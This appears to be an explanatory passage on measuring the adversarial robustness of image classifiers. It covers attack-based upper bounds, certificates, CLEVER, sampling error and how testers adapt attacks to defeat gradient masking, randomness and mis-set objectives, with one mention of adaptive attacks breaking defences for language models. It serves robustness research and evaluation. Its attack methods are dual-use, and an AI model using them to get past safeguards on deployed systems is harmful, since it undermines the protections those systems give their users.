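Suppose a classifier labels 300 of 1,000 test images correctly under every allowed change, and an attack causes errors on 500. The attacked accuracy is 50% and the true robust accuracy is 30%, so the obscurity, which is the gap between them, is 20 points. The tester sees only the attacked accuracy, and can conclude only that the true robust accuracy is at most 50%.

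Accuracy under attack is a valid upper bound on robust accuracy as long as every altered input stays within the budget and keeps its correct label. The attack doesn't have to be good. Even one that returns every image unchanged gives a valid bound, which is the ordinary accuracy. Testers can also combine attacks by counting an image toward the score only if all of them fail on it. Each added attack then either lowers the bound or leaves it unchanged.

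Ordinary test accuracy may be too high or too low, but its error shrinks as the test set grows, whereas attacked accuracy has an upward bias that more test images do not remove. Scionis and colleagues note that a high attacked accuracy may come from a strong defence or a weak attack, and that AutoAttack, the standard suite, gives testers no way to tell which. Uesato and colleagues suggest that it is more tractable to ask whether the test would find adversarial examples if the model had them.

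An attacked accuracy is also an average, so it is a poor guide to the most fragile inputs. Jung and Szyller built an audit to find them. They took the 1% of training images that seemed closest to the decision boundary and gave each one the label of the runner-up class. They trained a model on the altered data, using attacked images to make it robust, and then tried to perturb the relabelled images so that the model would return their original labels. Within a budget of 8/255, they succeeded on 91.1% of the images whose false label the model had learned. A conventional attack with the same budget succeeded on 36.8% of the test images that the model classified correctly. Because the auditors chose fragile images and taught the model wrong answers for them, the 91.1% is not an estimate of how often it would fail in use, but it shows how far the worst cases can lie from the average.

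### How PixelDefend lost its lead

In 2018 Uesato and colleagues measured how large obscurity could be in published defences. One defence, PixelDefend, tries to clean an image before classifying it. It uses a generative model trained on ordinary images to move each input towards a more probable image nearby. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, PixelDefend kept 75% accuracy against the strongest attack in its original evaluation, which transferred adversarial examples from the undefended network. Adversarial training, in which the model learns from attacked images, had scored 47% against a gradient-based attack at the same budget.

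Uesato and colleagues then attacked PixelDefend as a whole, including its cleaning step. PixelDefend's gradients were useless for this, so they used SPSA, which estimates a direction from pairs of queries. They also attacked three defences on ImageNet with methods suited to each.

| Defence | Dataset and budget | Earlier kind of attack | After the new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75% | below 10% |
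| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 47% | below 47% |
| JPEG compression | ImageNet, 2/255 | 15% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, 2/255 | 36% | below 1% |
| Guided denoiser | ImageNet, 2/255 | 75% | 0% |

The guided denoiser had won a public competition in which it faced more than 100 black-box attacks. Ordinary PGD, run on the denoiser and classifier together, reduced the classifier's accuracy to zero.

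The table's "below 47%" for adversarial training is an upper bound and does not reflect a large fall in accuracy. SPSA alone left this model with 51% accuracy, so it was a weaker attack here than the gradient-based PGD. SPSA succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of images. If an image counts as a survivor only when both attacks fail, the accuracy is about 46.8%.

The first evaluation put PixelDefend 28 points ahead of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, and the second put it about 37 points behind. The order reversed because the bound for PixelDefend fell by at least 65 points while the bound for adversarial training hardly moved.

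Even the new order was not proved, because 46.8% is only an upper bound on the adversarially trained model's robust accuracy. The true figure could in principle have been below PixelDefend's. Two results were evidence against this. SPSA, a very different kind of search, had found almost no new errors, and in small networks PGD came close to the exact optimum. Uesato and colleagues called the SPSA result "far from conclusive". PixelDefend's remaining accuracy was uncertain too, because attacking it took a lot of computation, and they warned that a longer search might find further errors.

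### Why two upper bounds don't give a ranking

Subtracting the equation for one model from the equation for another shows what a ranking by attacked accuracy takes for granted:

$$R_A - R_B = (S_A - S_B) - (O_A - O_B)$$

A model's obscurity is its attacked accuracy minus its true robust accuracy. If model A has higher attacked accuracy than model B, A is more robust only if its lead is greater than its obscurity minus B's. PixelDefend led adversarial training by 28 points in attacked accuracy, but its obscurity was at least 65 points. It was therefore the less robust model unless adversarial training's obscurity was above 37 points.

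Running the same attack on both models is reasonable, but it doesn't make their errors equally easy to find. A gradient-based attack may find nearly every error in one model and almost none in another. Attacking at many budgets and plotting a robustness curve doesn't help, because attacks bound the true curve on only one side. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) acknowledge this about their own curves in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*.

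To prove that model A is more robust than model B, a tester needs a lower bound on A's robustness and an upper bound on B's, but attacks can provide only the upper bound.

### Certificates as lower bounds

A certificate is a proof that no allowed change to a particular input will change the model's answer. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that have a certificate and that the model classifies correctly. Both conditions are necessary because a certified answer can still be wrong, as *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out. The model classifies every input that meets both conditions correctly under all allowed changes, so certified accuracy can't be higher than true robust accuracy.

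Certified accuracy can be much lower than true robust accuracy, because an input without a certificate may still be robust. A complete verifier would find either a proof of robustness or a counterexample for every input. For networks with the common ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, this problem is NP-complete, and the running time can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Most methods therefore return "unknown" for some inputs.

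Bound propagation is one such method. In its simplest form, interval bound propagation, the verifier starts with the range of values each pixel may take. It then computes the range of possible outputs for each unit in the first layer, uses those ranges to do the same for the second layer, and continues to the class scores. If the correct class's lowest possible score is above every other class's highest possible score, the input has a certificate.

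The ranges are valid but can be too wide. For example, a model might take a single input x and give the correct class a score of 2x and the wrong class a score of x. At x = 0.5 with a budget of 0.1, x lies between 0.4 and 0.6, so the correct score is at least 0.8 and the wrong score at most 0.6, which certifies the input. With a budget of 0.2, x lies between 0.3 and 0.7, so the correct score may be as low as 0.6 and the wrong score as high as 0.7, and the method can't certify the input. Yet the model can't err here, since 2x is greater than x for every positive x. The method fails because it compares the correct score at x = 0.3 with the wrong score at x = 0.7, and no single input can produce both.

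A branch-and-bound verifier handles such failures by splitting the problem into smaller cases. For x from 0.3 to 0.5, the correct score is at least 0.6 and the wrong score is at most 0.5. For x from 0.5 to 0.7, the correct score is at least 1.0 and the wrong score is at most 0.7. The correct score is higher in both cases, so the input is certified. In a deep network, the ranges widen from layer to layer, and the verifier may have too many cases to finish.

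Randomised smoothing avoids looking inside the network. The developer adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of the input, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. A small shift of the original image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the shares of the vote can't change abruptly. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ, and the two most common classes have probabilities p<sub>A</sub> and p<sub>B</sub>, the answer can't change within an ℓ2 distance of

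$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.25 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the certified distance is 0.125 × (1.28 + 1.28), or 0.32.

The developer has to estimate these probabilities from a finite number of copies, so the certificate holds only with a stated confidence. The number of copies also limits the distance that can be certified. If the developer accepts a 0.1% chance of a false certificate and every copy gets the same label, 200 copies certify a distance of at most 0.46, and 10,000 copies a distance of at most 0.80. The guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier, so the developer would have to deploy that classifier in place of the original and run the network many times for every input.

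The distance also has to match the threat model. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 produces a change with an ℓ2 size of 1.74, well outside a certified ℓ2 distance of 0.80. That certificate covers ℓ∞ changes only up to 0.80/√3,072, which is less than four brightness levels.

A wide gap between certified and attacked accuracy can have several causes. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports a smoothed classifier that withstood a transfer attack on 100% of inputs from one dataset but had a certified accuracy of 70%. The paper attributes the gap to its use of only 200 noisy copies. The attack was also weak, because the adversarial examples came from a different kind of model. In addition, the 100% counts only inputs that the classifier had classified correctly before the attack, while the certified figure counts all inputs.

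### Comparing intervals

A model's true robust accuracy lies between its certified accuracy and its attacked accuracy, provided both are measured on the same inputs with the same norm and budget.

| Model | Certified accuracy | Attacked accuracy | True robust accuracy lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35% | 60% | 35% and 60% |
| B | 30% | 50% | 30% and 50% |
| C | none available | 33% | 0% and 33% |

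C is less robust than A on these inputs, because C's upper bound is below A's lower bound. No future attack can change this, since a stronger attack on C would only lower its upper bound, and no attack can push A below 35%. We can't tell from the bounds whether A or B is more robust. Although both of A's bounds are higher than B's, A's true accuracy could be as much as 30 points above B's (60% against 30%) or 15 points below it (35% against 50%). We can't rank B and C either, since both could have a true accuracy of, say, 31%.

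For some real models the interval is now very narrow. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) trained pairs of networks with the same architecture. One network, the teacher, learned from attacked images. The other, the student, learned to match the teacher's answers on attacked images while keeping its own interval bounds tight. They then ran AutoAttack and a branch-and-bound verifier on both networks.

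| Dataset and budget (ℓ∞) | Model | Ordinary accuracy | Certified | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Teacher | 73.55% | about 0% | 41.99% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Student | 53.69% | 35.84% | 36.69% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Teacher | 99.43% | about 0% | 93.83% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Student | 98.85% | 93.98% | 94.64% |

The CIFAR-10 student's true robust accuracy lies in an interval less than one point wide, while the teacher's could be anywhere from about 0% to 42%. The teacher's lower bound is that low because the verifier failed to settle any of the first ten images within its 1,000-second limit, which is not evidence of weakness. The teacher may well be more robust than the student, as its attacked accuracy suggests, but nobody has proved it.

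On MNIST, the same kind of comparison does give a narrow proof. The student's certified accuracy of 93.98% is above the teacher's attacked accuracy of 93.83%, so the student is robust on at least 15 more of these 10,000 test images than the teacher, whatever attacks appear later.

It can also be impossible to tell which of two certified models is more robust. With a CIFAR-10 budget of 2/255, Melis and colleagues compared their training method, AD-CERT, with an earlier one called CC-DIST. The AD-CERT model had a certified accuracy of 65.20% and an attacked accuracy of 68.38%, compared with 59.80% and 69.97% for CC-DIST. A model's robust accuracy lies between these two figures, and AD-CERT's interval falls inside CC-DIST's, so either model could be the more robust. At 8/255 the intervals nearly separated, with a lower bound of 35.60% for AD-CERT and an upper bound of 35.69% for CC-DIST. If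 the attack had caused errors on ten more of CC-DIST's images, it would have shown that AD-CERT was more robust.

The gap is much wider when the best models of each kind come from different research programmes. The highest certified accuracy that Melis and colleagues list for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is 40.39%, from a specialised network called SortNet. Brau and colleagues put the best attacked accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 74%, for a model trained on 300 million generated images, but they don't state the budget. If it is the usual 8/255, the two figures are about 34 points apart. This difference doesn't measure either model's obscurity, because the figures belong to different models. But a developer who insists on a certificate has to give up the models that do best under attack. The developer also loses accuracy in ordinary use. The CIFAR-10 student above scores about 20 points lower than its teacher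 on unaltered images.

A certificate's reliability also depends on the program that issues it. Brau and colleagues describe a formal check of the reference code for GloRo, a method for training certifiable networks. The check uncovered flaws that allowed the code to certify a model on 98.42% of MNIST test images at an ℓ2 distance of 1.58, although an even larger share of the images had adversarial examples within that distance. Developers can guard against such flaws by attacking certified inputs. Jung and Szyller note that a single valid counterexample refutes a certificate, whereas a claim of, say, 50% attacked accuracy already allows for many errors, so one more does not refute it.

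### Scores that avoid attacks

Some robustness scores use neither an attack nor a proof. The best known is CLEVER. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) proposed it as a measure that would not depend on any particular attack and could handle large networks.

If the margin between the correct class and another class is 2, and no change to the input can reduce the margin faster than 8 per unit of distance, the answer can't change to that class within a distance of 2/8 = 0.25. The greatest possible rate of change is called the Lipschitz constant. Some networks are designed to have a known Lipschitz constant, so a single run is enough to certify a distance within which the answer can't change. For an ordinary network the constant is unknown, so we can't judge robustness from the margin alone. Brau and colleagues show an ordinary network whose margin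 on one CIFAR-10 image was 10.2 but fell to zero within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07. A network designed to have a Lipschitz constant of 1 had a certified distance of 0.24 on the same image.

CLEVER estimates the constant from a sample.

1. Choose 1,024 random points around the input, calculate the size of the margin's gradient at each, and keep the largest.
2. Repeat this 500 times, which gives 500 maxima.
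3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima. This is a distribution from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, and it has an upper limit.
4. Take the upper limit as the Lipschitz constant near the input, and divide the margin by it.

If the true constant is greater than the estimate, the score is too high. Suppose the fit gives 8 but a small region the sample missed has a slope of 20. CLEVER then reports a safe distance of 0.25 when the principle guarantees only 0.10.

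Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, summed up the objection as "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". His counterexample puts a rounding step in front of a vulnerable network. Rounding each pixel to one of 255 levels hardly alters the image, so the adversarial examples remain. But the output is now flat almost everywhere, with sudden jumps between levels, so nearly every sampled gradient is zero and CLEVER rates the network as extremely robust. Because a function with jumps has no Lipschitz constant, Goodfellow also gave a version that has one, with very steep ramps in place of the jumps. The narrower the ramps, the smaller the chance that any sample falls on one.

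Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* by calculating the gradient as though the rounding step passed the image through unchanged. They tested this on an ImageNet network with a coarser form of rounding. The average score against the runner-up class was 0.142 without rounding and 0.102 with it, so the rounding no longer inflated the score. This method works when the tester knows about the rounding step. Goodfellow had also warned of numerical failures that occur without notice, for example when a unit is so saturated that the computer rounds its gradient to zero. Weng and colleagues answered that such failures are less likely because CLEVER uses the scores before the final saturating step and samples many points, but the failures remain possible.

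The original paper's results show that the estimate can fail even without a rounding step. On Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, the CLEVER score was larger than the ℓ2 size of an actual adversarial change for 15% to 25% of images, depending on the target class, so the supposed lower bound was false for those images. For the two other ImageNet networks, this happened on at most 4% of images. In one test, an MNIST network with a defence called bounded ReLU had an average score of 3.31, although an attack needed an average change of only 2.35. Weng and colleagues point out that the excess on Inception-v3 was fairly small. That matters if the score is used as a rough measure of robustness, but a guarantee can't have exceptions of unknown number and size.

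*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) accordingly lists CLEVER among methods with statistical guarantees and notes its soundness problem. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) still describes it as an estimate from sampled gradients. The score can nevertheless help testers decide where to search further before release, because Weng and colleagues suggest that a stronger attack may exist when the CLEVER score is much smaller than the distance found by the best attack. But no CLEVER score can replace A's 35% in the comparison with C.

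### Sampling error

Every comparison so far concerns one set of test inputs, and a different set would have given slightly different figures. Developers want to know how the model will perform on the inputs it receives later.

Suppose a tester attacks models A and B on the same 1,000 inputs. Both models survive on 500 and both fail on 431. Only A survives on 40, and only B survives on 29. A's attacked accuracy is 54.0% and B's is 52.9%, a difference of 1.1 points. If the tester treats the two figures as separate surveys, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about ±4.4 points. But the inputs were the same, and the 931 on which the models agree don't favour either one. With b = 40, c = 29 and n = 1,000, the standard error of the difference is

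$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} = \frac{\sqrt{68.9}}{1{,}000} \approx 0.83 \text{ points}$$

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a margin of about ±1.6 points, so the difference probably lies between −0.5 and +2.7. A's lead could easily be due to chance. McNemar's test leads to the same conclusion. It computes the chance that 69 tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as 40 to 29, which is about 23%.

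Pairing narrows the margin of error because the same inputs tend to be easy or hard for both models. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), which covers tests of language models, recommends the paired calculation wherever practical, and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) also describes it as a way to gain precision without extra testing. It requires the tester to keep the result for each input, since two published percentages are not enough. When inputs come in related groups, such as several frames from one video, the calculation should treat each group as a unit, or it will overstate the precision.

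If the models kept disagreeing at the same rate, a tester would need about 2,200 shared inputs to shrink the margin to 1.1 points, and about 4,500 to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns against the shortcut of taking a sample size calculated for two separate surveys and reducing it to allow for the correlation between the models. When two models are close, this gives only about half the number of inputs needed.

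Sampling error also affects rankings based on certificates. Model A's certified accuracy of 35% is higher than model C's attacked accuracy of 33%, so A is more robust on the inputs tested. To judge whether that order would hold on new inputs, the tester can compare A's certificates with C's attack results input by input. Suppose that A has a certificate and C fails on 90 of 1,000 inputs, and that C survives and A has no certificate on 70. A's lead is 2.0 points with a margin of error of about ±2.5 points, so the order might not hold on a new sample. In the MNIST comparison, a lead of exactly 15 images would be statistically significant only if the two sets of results differed on fewer than about 59 of the 10,000 images.

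A larger test set shrinks this margin but does not reduce obscurity. If a 2018 test had compared PixelDefend with adversarial training on a million test images, using the original attacks, PixelDefend would have led by 28 points, with a margin of error of a small fraction of a point, even though adversarial training was more robust.

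## Why attacks fail unnoticed and how they are adapted to a model

One common reason an attack misses adversarial examples is gradient masking, in which the model's gradients don't help the attack find them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) uses the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that results from the design of a defence, whether intentional or not. An attack can also fail when the gradients are accurate but it optimises the wrong objective. Each cause needs a different correction, so a tester has to find out which one made the attack fail.

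### Vanishing gradients

PGD usually tries to raise the cross-entropy loss, which is calculated from the class scores after they are converted into probabilities. The gradient of this loss with respect to a wrong class's score is that class's probability. With respect to the correct class's score, it is that class's probability minus 1. Suppose the correct class scores 120 points more than any other. Each wrong class then has a probability of at most e⁻¹²⁰, or about 10⁻⁵², which is too small for the usual 32-bit arithmetic to represent. The computer rounds it to zero and the correct class's probability to 1, so every part of the gradient is zero and PGD leaves the input at its starting point.

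Defensive distillation, a defence from 2016, produces such extreme scores. In *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021), Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues repeated the defence's original evaluation on 100 test images and measured 95% accuracy. When they ran the attack on the scores themselves, which still change with the input, accuracy fell to 1%.

Gradients can also vanish in a long computation. PixelDefend cleans an image by running a network many times, and the gradient has to pass back through every run. If each of 100 runs shrank the gradient by a fifth, it would end up about five billion times smaller.

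### Steps without a derivative

Thermometer encoding, a defence published in 2018, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, a brightness of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Raising the brightness to 0.69 leaves the row unchanged, and raising it to 0.71 flips one digit. The ordinary gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, as with the rounding step that made CLEVER's result misleading. The designers built a special attack for these rows and used it to train the model. Under that attack, the model kept 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 0.031, about 8/255.

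Athalye and colleagues used backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) to attack models with steps that have no useful gradient. The attack runs the real model forwards, but when it computes the gradient backwards, it replaces the step with a smooth one that behaves similarly. For thermometer encoding, they replaced each jump with a ramp. Accuracy fell from 80% to 30%, below the 47% that ordinary adversarial training achieved without the encoding.

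Many defences clean the image with a step g that changes it very little, such as JPEG compression. The simplest substitute for g is then no change at all, which is how Weng and colleagues handled rounding. The attack computes the classifier's gradient at the cleaned image and applies it to the uncleaned one:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_z f(z)\,\Big|_{z = g(x)}$$

Each attack step is slightly wrong, so the attack usually needs more steps. The same method reduced PixelDefend's accuracy to 9%, in line with the result of under 10% that Uesato and colleagues obtained with SPSA. But the forward pass has to use the defense's real operation. When Athalye and colleagues used the substitute in both the forward and backward passes, the attack on PixelDefend did not work at all.

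### Randomness

Some defences alter the model or the image at random each time they run, so the gradient from one run applies only to that run. Suppose that raising a certain pixel increases the loss by 1 unit on average, with a standard deviation of 3 units between runs. If the increases are normally distributed, the gradient from a single run has the wrong sign for that pixel about 37% of the time. The average of ten runs has the wrong sign about 15% of the time, and the average of 100 almost never does. Attackers therefore average the gradient over many random draws at every step, a technique called expectation over transformation.

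Athalye and colleagues attacked stochastic activation pruning, a defence that randomly switches off units in each layer, by averaging the gradient over ten random draws at each step. The defence's designers had tested it only with a single gradient step. The averaging, together with a correction for a numerical fault, reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% at a budget of 0.031. Because a random model may be right on one run and wrong on the next, they also tried a stricter rule that counted an image as an error only if the model got it wrong ten times out of ten. Accuracy was still below 10%.

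Another defence resizes each image at random and pads it to a fixed size, which gives about 12,500 combinations of size and position. An attacker doesn't have to try every combination, because a change that works on enough random ones tends to work on the rest. The defence's designers thought it would be "computationally impossible" to attack a much larger set of combinations than they had tried. Athalye and colleagues drew new combinations at each step of their attack and reduced accuracy from 32.8% to 0%, again counting an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong in all ten runs.

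Gradients can be erratic even in a model with no randomness. In k-Winners-Take-All networks, the loss fluctuates sharply between neighbouring images. Pintor and colleagues smoothed out these fluctuations by averaging the loss over 2,000 random points around the image. They also ran the attack for longer and kept the best result of each search. With these changes, the model's accuracy under attack fell from 67% to 9%.

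### Imbalanced gradients

Even a smooth, repeatable gradient can lead the search in the wrong direction. Many attacks are designed to increase the highest score for a wrong class minus the score for the correct class. They can do this by raising the first score or lowering the second, which may require opposite changes to the input.

*Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a single input value that the attacker may move by up to 2 left or right. Moving it right lowers the correct score quickly at first, but the score levels off before the classifier makes an error. Moving it left raises the wrong score, slowly at first, until it overtakes the correct one. If the slopes at the start are 3 to the right and 1 to the left, the combined gradient points right. The attack therefore ends at +2, where the classifier is still correct, and misses the error at −2.

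Their corrected attack runs for 100 steps. The first 20 use only one of the two scores, alternating between them at each restart, and the other 80 use the difference. They tested it on 17 defences for CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. Under PGD, a defence called adversarial interpolation ranked first with 73.05% accuracy, nearly 28 points ahead of standard adversarial training (45.32%). Under the corrected attack, its accuracy fell to 45.07% and it ranked tenth. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy further, to 36.46%, compared with 44.45% for standard adversarial training. For six of the 17 defences, the corrected attack reduced accuracy to more than two points below the level reached by the best of four other single attacks.

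Three of the six used label smoothing, which trains a model to spread some probability evenly over the wrong classes. To see whether this was the cause, Ma and colleagues trained the same network with and without it. With standard adversarial training, label smoothing raised accuracy under PGD from 45.32% to 51.15%. Under the corrected attack, accuracy was 44.70% without label smoothing and 44.54% with it, so the apparent gain came entirely from making PGD less effective.

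### An objective that misses the defence

An attack can achieve its goal without causing an error. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, found this in defences that add dummy classes. Such a classifier for CIFAR-10 has 20 outputs instead of 10, with a dummy for every real class. During training, it learns to put attacked pictures of cats in the "dummy cat" class. In use, the system converts "dummy cat" back to "cat", so the final answer is still correct.

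Suppose an attacked picture of a cat gets a score of 3 for cat, 5 for dummy cat and 4 for dog. A standard attack compares the cat score with the highest of the others. It gets 3 − 5 = −2, which is negative and so looks like a success, although the system will answer "cat". To measure real success, the attack has to treat the two cat classes as one:

$$\max(z_{\text{cat}},\, z_{\text{dummy cat}}) - \max(\text{all other scores}) < 0$$

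Here the result is 5 − 4 = +1, so the search should continue. DAWA lowers both cat scores at once and gives more weight to whichever is higher. The weight on the real class is

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-c\,(z_{\text{cat}} - z_{\text{dummy cat}})}}$$

With c = 2, close to the best value in one of the tests, the example gives α = 0.02, so nearly all the weight goes to lowering the dummy score. If the two scores were equal, each would get half the weight.

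The researchers used a perturbation budget of 8/255 to attack three published CIFAR-10 models that combined the dummy classes with different kinds of adversarial training. The longer version of DAWA also targeted each wrong class in turn.

| Training method | No attack | AutoAttack (4,900 steps) | DAWA (100 steps) | DAWA (1,000 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 88.81% | 58.61% | 32.01% | 29.52% |
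| Consistency | 89.51% | 57.18% | 34.04% | 31.32% |
| MART | 80.65% | 50.18% | 40.65% | 39.83% |

The corrected attack reversed the ranking of the three models. On the first model, DAWA typically did more damage in three steps than AutoAttack did in 4,900.

### Checks that expose a failed attack

Each of these failures leaves traces. Testers look for results that would be impossible if the attack were finding every adversarial example.

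With an unlimited perturbation budget, an attack should reduce accuracy to zero, because the attacker could replace each image with one from another class. If the model still classifies any images correctly, the attack's search has failed.

A larger budget should never raise accuracy, as it seemed to in the chest X-ray tests. If accuracy keeps falling as the attack takes more steps, the search has not finished and the latest figure is too high. Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of steps to see whether the attack finds more errors. They say that gradient attacks on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, though one case needed a million. The designers of the ensemble diversity defence had used ten steps of PGD. Pintor and colleagues measured 48% accuracy with that setting and 0% with 100 steps.

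An attack without gradients should not beat one with gradients, because an attacker with full access can always ignore the gradients. Thermometer encoding failed this check in its designers' own tests. Adversarial examples made on a different model reduced its accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack left it at 80%. Carlini and colleagues advise comparing the attacks image by image, because their average success rates can be similar even if the gradient-free attack alone succeeds on many images. The check is weak for randomized models because most gradient-free attacks also fail on them. For these models, a tester can fix the random draw and confirm that the attack then succeeds.

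In *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, Gomes (2022) ran several of these checks on CIFAR-10 models. The table gives the accuracy of four of these models, with a perturbation budget of 8/255 unless stated otherwise.

| Model | No attack | Single step | PGD | PGD, unlimited budget | SPSA (no gradients) | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on PGD attacks | 66.0% | 35.0% | 29.5% | 0% | 39.0% | 27.5% |
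| Trained on large single-step attacks | 71.0% | 77.0% | 0% | 0% | 1.0% | 0% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 91.5% | 76.0% | 73.5% | 4.0% | 73.0% | 39.0% |
| Gradient clipping | 93.0% | 54.0% | 11.5% | 0% | 41.0% | 0% |

The first model behaved as expected. The second was more accurate under the single-step attack than with no attack, and doubling the attack's budget raised its accuracy further, to 88.5%. It had learned to make single-step attacks ineffective, but PGD reduced its accuracy to zero.

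Ma and colleagues say that the usual checks cannot detect imbalanced gradients. Yet adversarial interpolation, one of their main examples, fails two of the checks here: some images survived an attack with an unlimited budget, and SPSA did slightly better than PGD. Feature scattering, another of their examples, did fall to 0% accuracy with an unlimited budget, although AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 39.0% where PGD had left 67.5%.

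The last model shows that the checks can miss a weak attack. It passes the unlimited-budget check and the gradient-free check, but AutoAttack found errors on the 11.5% of images that the model had still classified correctly under PGD. Carlini and colleagues call their own checklist neither necessary nor sufficient.

### Indicators of attack failure

Most of these checks compare the final scores of several attacks. Pintor and colleagues wanted to detect failures by monitoring a single attack as it runs, so they defined six indicators that a program can compute for each image.

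1. Unavailable gradients: the gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error.
2. Unstable predictions: at 100 random points very close to the image, the loss differs by an average of 10% or more.
3. Silent success: the search found an adversarial example but went on to return a point that isn't one.
4. Incomplete optimization: in the last ten steps, the best loss so far still improved by at least 1% of its total range.
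5. Transfer failure: the result fools the substitute model that the attack used but not the real one.
6. Unconstrained failure: the attack fails even with an unlimited budget.

The third is a common programming error. Pintor and colleagues found that PGD returned its last point instead of its best one in the four most widely used attack libraries. On the k-Winners-Take-All network, 23% of images were silent successes, meaning that the attack found an adversarial example but returned a point that wasn't one.

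They then repeated the evaluations of seven published defences on 100 test images each and corrected whatever the indicators had flagged.

| Defence | Indicators flagged | Accuracy, original attack | Accuracy, corrected attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 1, 6 | 95% | 1% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 2, 3, 4, 6 | 67% | 9% |
| Random image transformations | 2, 3, 4 | 32% | 0% |
| Ensemble diversity | 4, 6 | 48% | 0% |
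| Detector of attacked images | 4, 6 | 77% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | 1, 5 | 74% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | 4, 6 | 75% | 3% |

For comparison, they attacked an undefended model and an adversarially trained one, whose accuracy under attack was 0% and 48%. No indicator flagged either evaluation. The researchers had chosen most of the seven defences because their original evaluations were known to be wrong, so the table shows that the indicators can recognize known failures, but not how often they would catch new ones.

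Two versions of PGD that set their own step sizes and differ only in their loss were both unreliable. On defensive distillation, the first left accuracy at 99% and the second at 0%. On the detector, the first left it at 3% and the second at 68%. The indicators help a tester see which loss is failing, but some corrections still need a person, especially those that change the attack's objective. Even after the corrections, two indicators flagged some images on the k-Winners-Take-All network, so its true robust accuracy may be below 9%.

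### How testers adapt an attack

An adaptive attack is one that a tester designs for a particular model or defence after learning exactly how it works. Only the threat model limits what the tester may do. The tester usually starts by getting the whole system to run, including any cleaning step or detector. An attack that leaves out one of these parts is in effect a transfer attack built against a different model. The JPEG defence had looked strong because its designers attacked the classifier without the compression.

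The tester then looks for the part that is stopping the attack. They can remove the defence, confirm that the attack succeeds on the remaining model, and restore the parts one at a time until the attack fails. If the cause is a step without a derivative, the tester can use a smooth substitute, and if it is randomness, they can average over it. If gradients vanish, they can use a different loss or avoid differentiating through the long computation.

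The attack's objective may also have to change, so that it is met only when the complete system makes an error that matters. Deep neural rejection, for example, adds a class for suspicious images, and PGD sometimes got stuck in that class. Pintor and colleagues used an objective that avoided the rejection class and ran the attack for longer, which reduced accuracy under attack from 75% to 3%.

A faulty attack makes any model look robust, so Carlini and colleagues recommend trying a new attack first on a model known to be weak. If the developers change the defence after seeing the results, the tester has to adapt the attack again. Athalye and colleagues compare running this final attack to measuring accuracy on test data not used in training.

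### The record of adaptive attacks

In 2018, Athalye and colleagues examined all nine defences accepted at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a certificate. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. New attacks defeated six of the seven completely, leaving at most 9% accuracy when each defence was used alone, and partly defeated the other, Defense-GAN, leaving 55% accuracy on MNIST. The remaining two defences were forms of adversarial training, and the attacks did not refute their claims. One had 47% accuracy at a budget of 0.031, and the other had only 15% at half that budget.

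Each attack stayed within the threat model stated in the paper it targeted, so the attacks showed that the original evaluations were wrong, not just too narrow. One of the six, however, was proposed as a way to detect adversarial examples, and its designers told Athalye and colleagues that they did not intend it as a defence.

Carlini and colleagues published guidelines on evaluation in 2019. In 2020, Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Mądry examined 13 more defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. According to Pintor and colleagues, all 13 had appeared after the guidelines, and the original evaluations had overestimated the robustness of every one. Many of the designers had tried to adapt their attacks, so knowing that attacks must be adapted was evidently not enough. In October 2025, researchers reported that adaptive attacks had also defeated 12 published defences for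 language models.

These counts show that a designer's own evaluation is poor evidence that a defence works, even when it includes white-box attacks and has passed peer review. They don't give the failure rate of defences in general. The 2018 study covered every eligible paper at one conference, but researchers who look for defences to break may choose ones that seem weak.

### Language models as attackers

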